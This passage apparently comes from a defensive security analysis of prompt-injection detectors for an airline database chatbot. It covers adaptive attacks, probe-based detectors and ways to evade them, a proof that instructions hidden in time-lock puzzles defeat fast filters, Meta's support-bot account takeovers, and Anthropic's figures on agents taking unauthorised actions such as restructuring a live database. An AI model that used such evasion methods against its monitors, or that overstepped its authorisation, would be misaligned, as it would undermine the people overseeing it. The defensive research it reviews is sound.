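If tries were independent, an attacker who made 20 against a detector with 95% recall would have a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. With 99% recall, the chance would be 18% after 20 tries and 63% after 100. Real tries are not independent. A detector might catch every version of an attack, so that retrying achieves nothing, or the attacker might learn from the refusals and need fewer tries than these figures suggest. Recall is also an average over a list of attacks that someone else wrote, while an attacker needs only one message that works and can then reuse it.

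*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

### What an adaptive test has to specify

The result of an adaptive test depends on what the attacker knows, what feedback the attacker gets, how many tries are allowed and what counts as success. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that fixes all four. Its dataset has 38,675 pairs of web pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in that one contains an injection. Most of the injections come from real websites. A program called BrowseSafe-Adapt uses these injections as starting points for attacks on browser agents, which read web pages and act on them for a user.

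In BrowseSafe-Adapt, each case has a user's task, a page and an attacker's goal, which the researchers define before the first try. BrowseSafe-Adapt runs the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, messages and invented private data, then compares the agent's answer and any changes in the sandbox with the goal. If the attack failed, a language model revises the injection, using a record of what the agent did and which parts of the goal were not met. The model may not change the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox returns to its starting state before every try, so nothing left over from one attempt can help the next.

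Injections that originally worked on only a few percent of tasks reached success rates of up to 95% after revision. The average across agents was 79%. These figures show how often the agents did what the attacker wanted, so they are not miss rates for a detector. The design would carry over to the airline's chatbot, though:

| Choice | BrowseSafe-Adapt | A test of the airline's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
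| Knowledge | The task, the page and the goal | What any customer can see, or also the detector's code in a worst-case test |
| Feedback | The agent's actions and the unmet parts of the goal | Answers and refusals |
| Tries | A fixed maximum per case | As many messages as a customer could send before staff react |
| Success | A fixed check of the answer and the sandbox | The chatbot reveals an invented booking planted in another account |

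With a planted booking, nobody has to judge whether an answer was harmful. The airline would also learn more from the success rates after one, ten and a hundred tries than from a single final percentage, because it could estimate how often attacks would succeed within the number of tries its session limits allow.

### Detectors that read internal activity

An attacker can freely choose the words of a message but has less direct control over how a language model processes them. Some detectors therefore examine the model's internal values. A model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector in dozens of successive layers. The last token's vector gathers information from all the earlier tokens and determines what the model writes next. A probe is a simple classifier that reads these vectors.

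Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, published in October 2025, use a probe to check whether outside data contains an instruction. They pass the data through an open model, by default Llama 3.1 8B, and take the last token's vector *h* from one layer. The probe then calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

and flags the data if *p* is above 0.5. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on 20,000 texts, half of them with a planted instruction. The researchers tried every layer and kept the one that worked best. Their reasoning is that a model trained to follow instructions has to represent, somewhere, whether there is an instruction to follow. In support of this, no layer gave good results in a version of Llama without that training.

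PIShield wrongly flagged an average of 0.5% of harmless texts and missed 1.4% of attacks. Protect AI's classifier missed 76% of the same attacks. A check took about 0.03 seconds.

PIShield would suit the rows that the airline's database returns. It would be useless on customers' messages, because "cancel my booking" is an instruction too. It could also raise false alarms on rows where passengers have written "please seat us together" in the special-requests field. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that harmless instructions in the data can have this effect.

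They also tested PIShield against an attacker with full access to the chatbot's model, the detection model and the probe. An automated search rewrote each injection for 100 rounds, rewarding versions that looked harmless to the probe and made the chatbot give the attacker's chosen answer. PIShield missed 2% of the attacks in one collection of 100 texts and none in three others.

Zou and colleagues suggest that steering the model conflicts with evading detection, since text that steers the model also becomes easier to detect. But a search that was too weak would produce the same result. A useful control would be to run the search with fooling the probe as its only goal. If it failed even at that, its failure to do both would be weak evidence of PIShield's robustness.

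### Predicting whether the model will obey

A planted instruction does no harm if the chatbot ignores it. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, published in August, therefore use one probe for whether the data contains an injection and another for whether the model will obey it. Both probes read the model's attention. A model has many attention heads, each with its own pattern of how much weight it gives to earlier tokens. For each head, the researchers add up the attention that the last token gives to the developer's instructions and to the data:

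$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}}}$$

If a head gives 60% of its attention to the instructions, 20% to the data and the rest to formatting marks, ρ is 0.75. If an injection changes these shares to 30% for the instructions and 50% for the data, ρ falls to 0.375. The full formula also adds a tiny constant to prevent division by zero.

The presence probe is trained on clean and attacked texts. The breach probe is trained only on attacks, each labelled by whether the model followed the injected instructions. BASIS blocks a request only if both probes give it a high score. In the main tests, the presence probe separated attacked from clean texts perfectly on all six models, but its score only weakly predicted whether an attack would work, with an AUC of 0.71 compared with 0.95 for the breach probe.

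The combination avoids many needless refusals. In one test, Qwen3-8B classified texts as positive or negative. With the most protective prompt, the model resisted all 500 attacks, so a detector that blocks every injection would have refused 500 requests needlessly, while BASIS refused none. With the two least protective prompts, BASIS refused 9% to 12% of the requests in which the model would have resisted the attack, and let 2% to 4% of all attacks succeed.

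This would help airline staff who need a booking that contains text planted by someone else. When the user is the attacker, there is usually no legitimate request to preserve. The airline should still log the attacks that BASIS lets through as harmless, because a session monitor can use failed attempts as evidence.

Qin and colleagues ran automated searches for attacks against BASIS in four settings, with 50 attacks in each, and gave the searches access to the probes' scores. Before any blocking, between 90% and 100% of these attacks steered the model, compared with 10% of ordinary attacks. In the hardest setting, where the search tried to lower the breach score, 45 of the 50 attacks steered the model. BASIS caught 33 of those 45, a recall of 73% compared with 94% for ordinary attacks, and the other 12 succeeded. In the remaining three settings, BASIS caught every attack that steered the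 model.

With so few attacks, the true recall in the hardest setting could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. All four settings also used the same model, task and prompt.

### Which internal signals track successful attacks?

In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey of the security company Operant AI compared five internal signals in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* For each of two open models, they collected 2,000 indirect injections and 1,000 harmless texts in the same format, and recorded which attacks the model obeyed. They used AUC to measure how well each signal separated successful and failed attacks from the harmless texts.

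| What the signal measures | Qwen: successful attacks | Qwen: failed attacks | Gemma: successful attacks | Gemma: failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection (PIShield) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts the model could put into words (J-lens) | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention drawn away from the user's task (Attention Tracker) | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
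| Resemblance of the data to a system instruction (Role Confusion) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Recent exposure to an injection (probe by Dong and colleagues) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, on both models. The other three were better at detecting attacks that worked. Gupta and Tembey argue that an obvious injection leaves a strong sign but is easy for the model to reject, while a subtler one leaves a weaker sign and has more influence on the answer. Chen and colleagues found a related gap without looking inside the models. Some models flagged an injection when asked to look for one, yet followed the same injection while carrying out a task.

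An adaptive attacker discards the attempts that fail, so a detector that scores well on a list of mostly failed attacks can still be weak against the ones the attacker keeps. On Qwen, 60% of the attacks had failed, which raised PIShield's overall AUC to 0.793. Its AUC on the successful attacks was only 0.637.

The comparison is not entirely fair to PIShield, which received the user's task together with the data instead of the data alone. The successful attacks may also differ from the failed ones in wording or length. Gupta and Tembey had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions, all made in the same way, and these account for 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma. They account for only 7% on Qwen, where PIShield's gap was even larger, so they cannot fully explain the gap. Whoever strengthened the attacks saw the models' responses but no detector scores, so the study doesn't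 show how easily an attacker could evade Attention Tracker, the signal that did best on successful attacks.

### Are independent signals harder to evade together?

A developer could combine detection signals that work in different ways. Munirathinam (2026) argues in *Beyond Pattern Matching* that several independent signals are harder to evade at once than a single, stronger signal. Munirathinam's open-source detector, prompt-shield, borrows methods from other fields. One component compares a message with known attacks the way biologists align DNA sequences, allowing for substitutions and gaps. Another looks for a sudden change in writing style within a document, which may mean that a second author has added something.

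Both components failed when Munirathinam used knowledge of their published code to rewrite attacks. The alignment detector caught 19 of 20 ordinary attacks and the style detector caught all 20, but neither caught any of the 20 attacks rewritten to evade it. Munirathinam then ran the attacks that had evaded the style detector through the complete system of 34 detectors, which caught all 20. With its language-model classifier switched off, the system still caught 14.

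That only partly supports the argument, because those attacks targeted one component and were not designed to evade the others. In a separate test of 30 non-adaptive injections hidden in business documents, the system without the classifier caught 22. Some skilled Gandalf players also beat the combined defence, which shows that a stack can fail.

The argument's logic is half right. Adding a layer that leaves the text unchanged cannot make evasion easier, but several weak layers together are not necessarily harder to evade than one strong layer.

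Layered defenses can be much weaker if an attacker can tell which layer blocked a message. Suppose five independent layers each let through one random message in ten. Only about one message in 100,000 gets past all five. But if the refusals reveal which layer blocked the message, the attacker can work on one layer at a time. About 50 tries may then be enough, roughly ten per layer, as long as changes that get past one layer don't cause another to block the message. A chatbot should therefore give the same refusal whichever layer caused it.

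### Why the results disagree

The published adaptive results range from almost no misses to complete failure, but the tests set the attackers very different tasks.

| Test | Attacker's knowledge | Did the attack have to steer a model? | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Everything, including the probe | The search aimed for it, but the miss rate does not require it | 100 rounds per attack | 0–2% missed |
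| BASIS, hardest setting | The probes' scores | Yes | 50 attacks | 27% of working attacks missed |
| prompt-shield, single components | The published code | No model took part | One rewriting of 20 attacks | All missed |
| prompt-shield, complete system | The code of one component | No model took part | The same rewriting | None missed |

The results differ partly because not every test required the attack to steer a model. Munirathinam's rewritten attacks had to keep their meaning, but nobody checked whether a chatbot would obey them. Some might have failed, so the complete failure of the single components may overstate the danger. The BASIS test counts only attacks that worked. Zou and colleagues suggest that evading detection and steering the model may conflict, but 12 of 50 attacks in the BASIS test did both.

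It also matters who designed the attack. In all four rows, the defence's own developers did. Knowing its weak points helps them, but they have little reason to keep searching once the defence has withstood their attacks. Nasr and colleagues did have a reason to keep searching. AdvGuard's good result against attackers who could react calls for the same caution, because its developers ran that test.

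Attacker effort is the hardest part to compare, because a hundred rounds of automated search, one rewrite by an expert and a week of attempts by a determined customer can't be measured in the same unit. A low miss rate is evidence of protection only against attackers who try about as hard as the tester did. A successful evasion is stronger evidence because it proves that a way past the detector exists, though it gives little indication of how often real attackers would find it.

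### What no filter of meaning can do

Some limits remain however hard defenders work. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a filter that judges texts by meaning could ever be perfect.

The argument for texts that contain programs uses Rice's theorem, a result from 1953. According to the theorem, no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have it or none do. Some programs are harmful and others aren't, so no filter can recognise all harmful code without mistakes. The theorem concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory. It also doesn't prevent a filter from being right about most programs, and antivirus software is useful despite the same limit.

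Their other main result concerns the model's answers and rests on these assumptions:

- The model can apply any reversible change to its answer that the user describes, such as a cipher.
- The user may know how to reverse the change, and the filter does not know which changes the user can reverse.
- A forbidden text remains forbidden in disguise, because the user can recover it.

For any permitted answer and any forbidden one, some reversible change turns the forbidden text into the permitted one. The permitted answer might therefore be the forbidden one in disguise, so a filter that must block forbidden answers with certainty has to reject it. The same reasoning applies to every answer, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

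Users can also combine answers that are harmless separately, as with the two permitted totals that revealed Dodd's salary. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and rely on measures such as access control. They don't prove that filtering the user's messages is impossible in general, and their results don't cover detectors that read the model's internal activity.

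### Instructions that a fast filter cannot find

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study filters on the user's messages in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They assume that the filter is much faster than the model it protects, which is usually true because operators want filtering to use little compute. They also assume that there are many different innocent messages and that cryptographic time-lock puzzles exist.

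A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version they use, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *n*:

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

The maker can take a shortcut because they know the two prime numbers whose product is *n*. With *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver needs ten squarings to reach 16. The maker instead divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculates 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and far more squarings, and cryptographers believe that nobody can skip the squarings without knowing the primes.

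In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of such a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like random digits. The attacker then writes a message that reads like an innocent one, using these digits to make the arbitrary word choices that any message involves. The model in the proof recovers the digits, solves the puzzle and obeys the hidden instruction. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell the message from an innocent one.

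Ball and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing one model for which every fast filter fails. They concede that the model's behaviour may be contrived, since it is built to look for hidden puzzles, but argue that weaknesses which once looked artificial have caused real losses in cryptography, including a theft of more than $60 million from the Ethereum network in 2016. Those losses are a reason for caution, but they don't show that any chatbot in use behaves like the model in the proof.

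Two further theorems also cover slower filters, including ones more powerful than the model, as long as they cannot break standard encryption. These theorems assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key and holding the matching private key. A fourth theorem shows that filters on answers can fail in the same way when harm is difficult to judge, though Ball and colleagues note that such a filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to judge.

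### What this leaves open for a narrow chatbot

Both papers are mainly about general-purpose models that already contain dangerous knowledge, whereas the airline's secrets are in its database. If a row-level rule prevents the chatbot from reading other passengers' bookings, it can't leak them, even in cipher. Harm is also much easier to judge than in Ball and colleagues' theorem, because a booking either belongs to customer 4127 or doesn't. Ordinary software can check this when the rows leave the database, before the model can rewrite them.

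Rice's theorem also matters less here, because the airline only needs to know which tables and columns a query names, not everything the query might do. A program can read those names from the SQL.

A narrow task also lets the airline restrict the chatbot's inputs and outputs. Glukhov and colleagues describe a system of fixed templates, such as a sentence with blanks for a city and a departure time. The operator can check every template in advance, and a disguised secret is very unlikely to match one by chance. The researchers warn that templates for answers are not enough if the user can still give the model arbitrary instructions, because a user can extract a secret through a series of yes-or-no questions even when the model has only two permitted answers.

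Request templates undermine the assumption behind Ball and colleagues' proof. A choice from a menu of 16 requests carries only four bits, too few for an encrypted instruction. This protection disappears if customers can fill the templates' blanks with text of any length and the model reads it. An airline that wants to accept any question in any wording can't use the menu. It can still run a filter as powerful as the chatbot's own model, a case the main theorem doesn't cover, though its answers will be slower.

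Neither paper predicts how often a real detector will fail. A proof that no filter is perfect holds whether a filter misses half of all attacks or one in a million. The proofs also cover only harm contained in the text of a message or an answer, whether open or disguised. They don't cover misuse like the gate agent's searches for a former partner, which even a filter with unlimited computing power would not find in the text.

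## Incidents and penetration tests on deployed chatbots

In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's support chatbot to help take over thousands of Instagram accounts. No published account mentions generated SQL, so this was probably not a prompt-to-SQL injection. But like the airline's chatbot, Meta's took requests in ordinary language and acted on individual users' records.

### The abuse of Meta's support assistant

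Meta (2026) launched its AI support assistant in March, promising that it would solve account problems and not just suggest solutions. The assistant could report scams, change privacy and profile settings, and reset passwords, and typically responded in under five seconds. Most of these actions worked only on Facebook at first. In selected cases in the US and Canada, Meta was also starting to offer the assistant to people locked out of their Facebook or Instagram accounts.

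Access control is difficult for locked-out users. A row-level rule takes the customer's number from the login, so it doesn't work for someone who can't log in. Systems usually verify these users by sending a link to the email address already on the account, since only the owner should be able to open it.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, attributes the failure to a bug. Users could ask the tool to email them a password reset link, but the system did not properly check that the address they gave was the one on the account. It sent links to addresses that had never been associated with the account. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof such as a code from a phone.

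The attackers' requests resembled ordinary support requests. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, one of the first reports, describes a short, polite message about connecting an account to a new address, much like one an owner who had lost access to an old mailbox might write. A keyword list would not have flagged it, and an intent classifier would probably have labelled it account recovery, which was the assistant's job. Telling the thief from the owner required checking Meta's records.

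Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. Meta calls its counts an upper bound because some of the resets may have come from the real owners. It is unclear whether the total is worldwide or only for the United States, but it probably includes users in other countries. Nebraska and Maine, with about 3.4 million inhabitants between them, had 67 cases, and at that rate the whole country would have had fewer than 7,000.

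The starting date is also uncertain. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 404 Media saw messages between hackers suggesting the flaw had been around for several months. Both dates could be right if some people knew of the flaw before anyone used it on the accounts that Meta later traced.

The victims included the Obama White House account and the cosmetics chain Sephora. SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* mentions reports that attackers sold some of the accounts. Short account names were especially attractive. The hackers put the resale value of the ones they took at more than half a million dollars (Krebs on Security, 2026).

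Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled the reset links already sent. It also required owners of affected accounts to prove their identity before logging in again. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) mentions reports of takeovers continuing after that, though some of those victims may have noticed late.

Before relaunching the tool, Meta planned to repair the comparison between the address a user gives and the address on the account. This ordinary software check doesn't require a better language model or a detector. An airline could go further by applying least privilege to the reset action, rather than to a table, and giving the chatbot no control over the address. The model could only request a reset for customer 4127, and separate software would send the link to the address on file, so nothing the customer typed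 could make the model redirect it.

Some users really have lost access to their old email account and need another way to prove who they are. Meta had been offering an optional selfie video for this. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts* repeats a claim that attackers fooled automated identity checks with AI-generated video. Meta doesn't mention this in its letter.

### Was it prompt injection?

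Press accounts differ on whether the case was a prompt injection. The Decoder calls it one, with expensive consequences, and also reports the view that it was a textbook confused deputy, since the assistant could change accounts in ways that the people talking to it could not. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, thinks it hardly qualifies as an injection, because Meta gave the chatbot the power to hand over accounts and people asked it to do so.

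Meta's explanation supports Willison's view. In the letter, one of the company's lawyers insists that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and places the bug in a separate part of the code. If so, the attackers did not have to make the model disobey its operator's instructions. The attack would count as prompt injection if Meta had told the assistant to refuse unfamiliar addresses and the attackers had persuaded it to accept them. However, the evidence for Meta's account is its lawyer's letter, and the company has reason to blame a missing check rather than an AI system that strangers could persuade.

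Krebs on Security quotes a third comparison, from Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, who likens the case to the old practice of tricking human support staff into giving access to someone else's account. The comparison fits the attackers' side well but the defenders' side less well. A chatbot that answers in five seconds can repeat the same mistake far more often than one employee can, and it won't alert a colleague when an unusual number of people change their email address.

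How developers label the case affects the lesson they take from it. Those who call it prompt injection may buy a detector for incoming messages, although the messages in this case contained almost nothing to detect. All three readings are compatible with the same fix, a check outside the model that no wording can influence.

### Which signals could have shown it?

Without Meta's logs, any answer to this is analysis and not a finding.

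Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) describes systems that recognise the device a person usually uses and the places they usually log in from. The attackers reportedly made their requests appear to come from the victim's region, so checking location alone would have made them look more like the owner. Their device was presumably unfamiliar, but that is weak evidence of an attack during account recovery, because people often need help after losing or breaking a phone.

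Checking for a combination of changes might have worked better. Meta's launch post describes a takeover that its AI prevented by detecting a login from a new location, a password change and profile edits, each of which looked harmless separately. The post gives no error rates for this system. In the Instagram case, the login from a new location was probably missing, and the password change and profile edits came after the attacker already had the account. Detection at that stage could have shortened a takeover or stopped a sale, but it could not have prevented the reset.

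The rate of requests for any single account would have been hard to use for detection, since attackers needed only one reset per victim. Across all accounts, the 20,225 takeovers in 44 days average about 460 a day, though the daily numbers were surely uneven because instructions began to circulate widely only at the end of May. Meta could have looked for a device, network or email address used to recover many accounts. An attacker who used a new email address for each victim would have avoided the email check.

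The most useful signal would have been a count of reset links sent to addresses that were not on the account. If the check works, that count should be zero, because the system refuses such requests before sending anything, even when an honest user has mistyped an address or lost access to an old one. A single link would be reason to investigate. Correct behaviour never sets off this alarm, so it avoids the base-rate problem and needs no estimate of anyone's intent. The airline could similarly count returned database rows whose `customer_id` differs from that of the logged-in user. The count would need separate code, since a monitor that relied on the broken check would also report zero.

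Victims were another source of evidence, but some told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about their problem. An operator that automates support can easily miss complaints that would reveal faults in the automation.

### Two professional tests, and what 130 failures imply

In Synack's *Hidden Database Access in Your AI Stack*, a tester describes a chatbot that disclosed the structure of its database even though its intent filter refused every direct attempt. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) reports a test in which the security company Quarkslab got a customer's support assistant to leak internal data after about 130 failed attempts.

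Both companies sell this kind of testing, so they have less reason to publish tests that find nothing. Their reports prove that such failures happen in systems built for real use, but can't show how common the failures are. Quarkslab also tested a pre-production copy, where its attempts could not stand out among real customers' messages or alarm staff who might have stopped the test.

Session monitoring might have stopped Quarkslab's testers, who failed 130 times before they got anything, depending on what the monitor counted and for how long. Counting refusals would not have stopped the attackers who targeted Meta, because they could succeed with their first request.

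Suppose every failure counts as a flag, and the chatbot ends a session at the third flag, as in one of the lockout rules tested on the Gandalf data. An attacker who opens a new session each time would reach attempt 131 in the 44th session. With a limit of 20 flags, the attacker would reach it in the seventh. Applying the 20-flag limit to the account instead of the session would stop the attacker at attempt 20, long before the first leak. El Yadini's team replayed promising messages in fresh sessions to see whether they worked reliably, so a counter that resets each session would miss part of the pattern even if the attacker wasn't trying to evade it.

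An account's flags cannot accumulate forever, though. At the 2.7% false positive rate from the flight-database test, an honest user collects 20 false flags in about 740 messages, so a gate agent who sends 40 messages per shift would be locked out after 19 shifts. Letting flags expire after a week would protect the agent, but it would also help attackers who work slowly, as AdvGuard's resets do.

It can also be unclear what counts as a failed attempt. A detector in front of the chatbot produces a flag that software can count, but the model itself declines in ordinary prose. An attempt that gets a harmless answer may leave no refusal in the log, and some of Quarkslab's failed attempts are listed only as producing no leak.

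A refusal count is useful only while the attacker is still searching for a message that works. Once they find one, they can send it from a new account with no refusals or give it to someone else. During the search, the airline would have to learn what the attacker is after and fix the vulnerability, as well as lock the account.

The 130 failures also don't reliably measure the assistant's resistance to attack. By the 3/*n* rule of thumb, 129 failures suggest a success rate below roughly 2.3%, but only for more attempts of the same kind. The first 129 attempts all asked the assistant about itself, and the leak came soon after the testers changed their approach.

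### What operators report from live use

Public figures on alarm volumes and false positive rates for live database chatbots are hard to find, because companies do not have to publish the attacks they block or the customers they block by mistake. They only have to notify the authorities of many data breaches. The available figures come from similar systems.

The UK government ran two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about public services. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 jailbreak attempts. A separate call to a language model checks incoming messages for such attempts (*GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*), and another checks the answers for personal information and other unwanted content.

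The 508 attempts confirm that members of the public attack government chatbots. The detector's recall can't be calculated from this count, because it leaves out any attempts that went unnoticed. The stakes were also lower than at an airline. The chatbot takes no actions on users' behalf, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a description by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It answers only from published guidance, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A successful jailbreak could embarrass the government, but it couldn't extract a citizen's records from public guidance.

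Microsoft has reported real-world indirect injection, finding more than 50 distinct hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The prompts were meant to make people's AI assistants favour those companies in later recommendations. They came from businesses rather than criminal gangs, which suggests that a database chatbot may also encounter text planted by people who think of it as marketing. The count doesn't show how many assistants obeyed the prompts.

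Microsoft sells a monitoring product for repeated direct injection attempts. It combines injection alerts from the company's Copilot assistant with other security signals about the same attacker. Help Net Security's *Microsoft details AI prompt abuse techniques targeting AI assistants* quotes Microsoft's warning that attempts to access sensitive information can go unnoticed without proper logging. The warning is probably true, but Microsoft also has a commercial interest in making it.

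The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether the agent may take potentially risky actions that would otherwise need the user's approval. The classifier first runs a fast filter that tends towards blocking, then a slower model that reasons about whatever the filter flags. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, 52 real actions that went beyond what an employee had authorised, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

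| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the number of unauthorised actions that got through. The test included only 52 unauthorised actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. These actions were mistakes by an overeager agent, not attacks. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent tried to restructure a live database with no attacker involved.

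With these error rates, a detector screening the airline's 100,000 messages would catch 83 of the 100 attacks and raise about 400 false alarms. About 17% of its alarms would be real, compared with 3.4% for the detector from the flight-database test, but it would miss 12 more attacks. This is only a rough guide because Anthropic's classifier judges actions rather than messages.

A blocked action causes the user little disruption in this system. The agent receives the reason for the refusal and usually finds a safer way to do the task. A human takes over only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. GROUND, the business analytics system that checks its own SQL, handles rejected queries in much the same way. On a public chatbot, the reason for a refusal should go only to the model, since an attacker could learn from it.

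Anthropic also reports that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests, and pay less attention as they see more of them. Most of the actions are harmless, so careful users would also approve most requests. Still, these findings are a warning for designs like AskDB that rely on a person to read the plan before typing "yes".

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the data the agent has read, so text planted in that data can't reach the classifier directly. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A request to tidy up some work, for instance, does not authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history. In the airline's case, a model may correctly identify a query as reading another passenger's booking and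 still accept a vague remark in the chat as permission.
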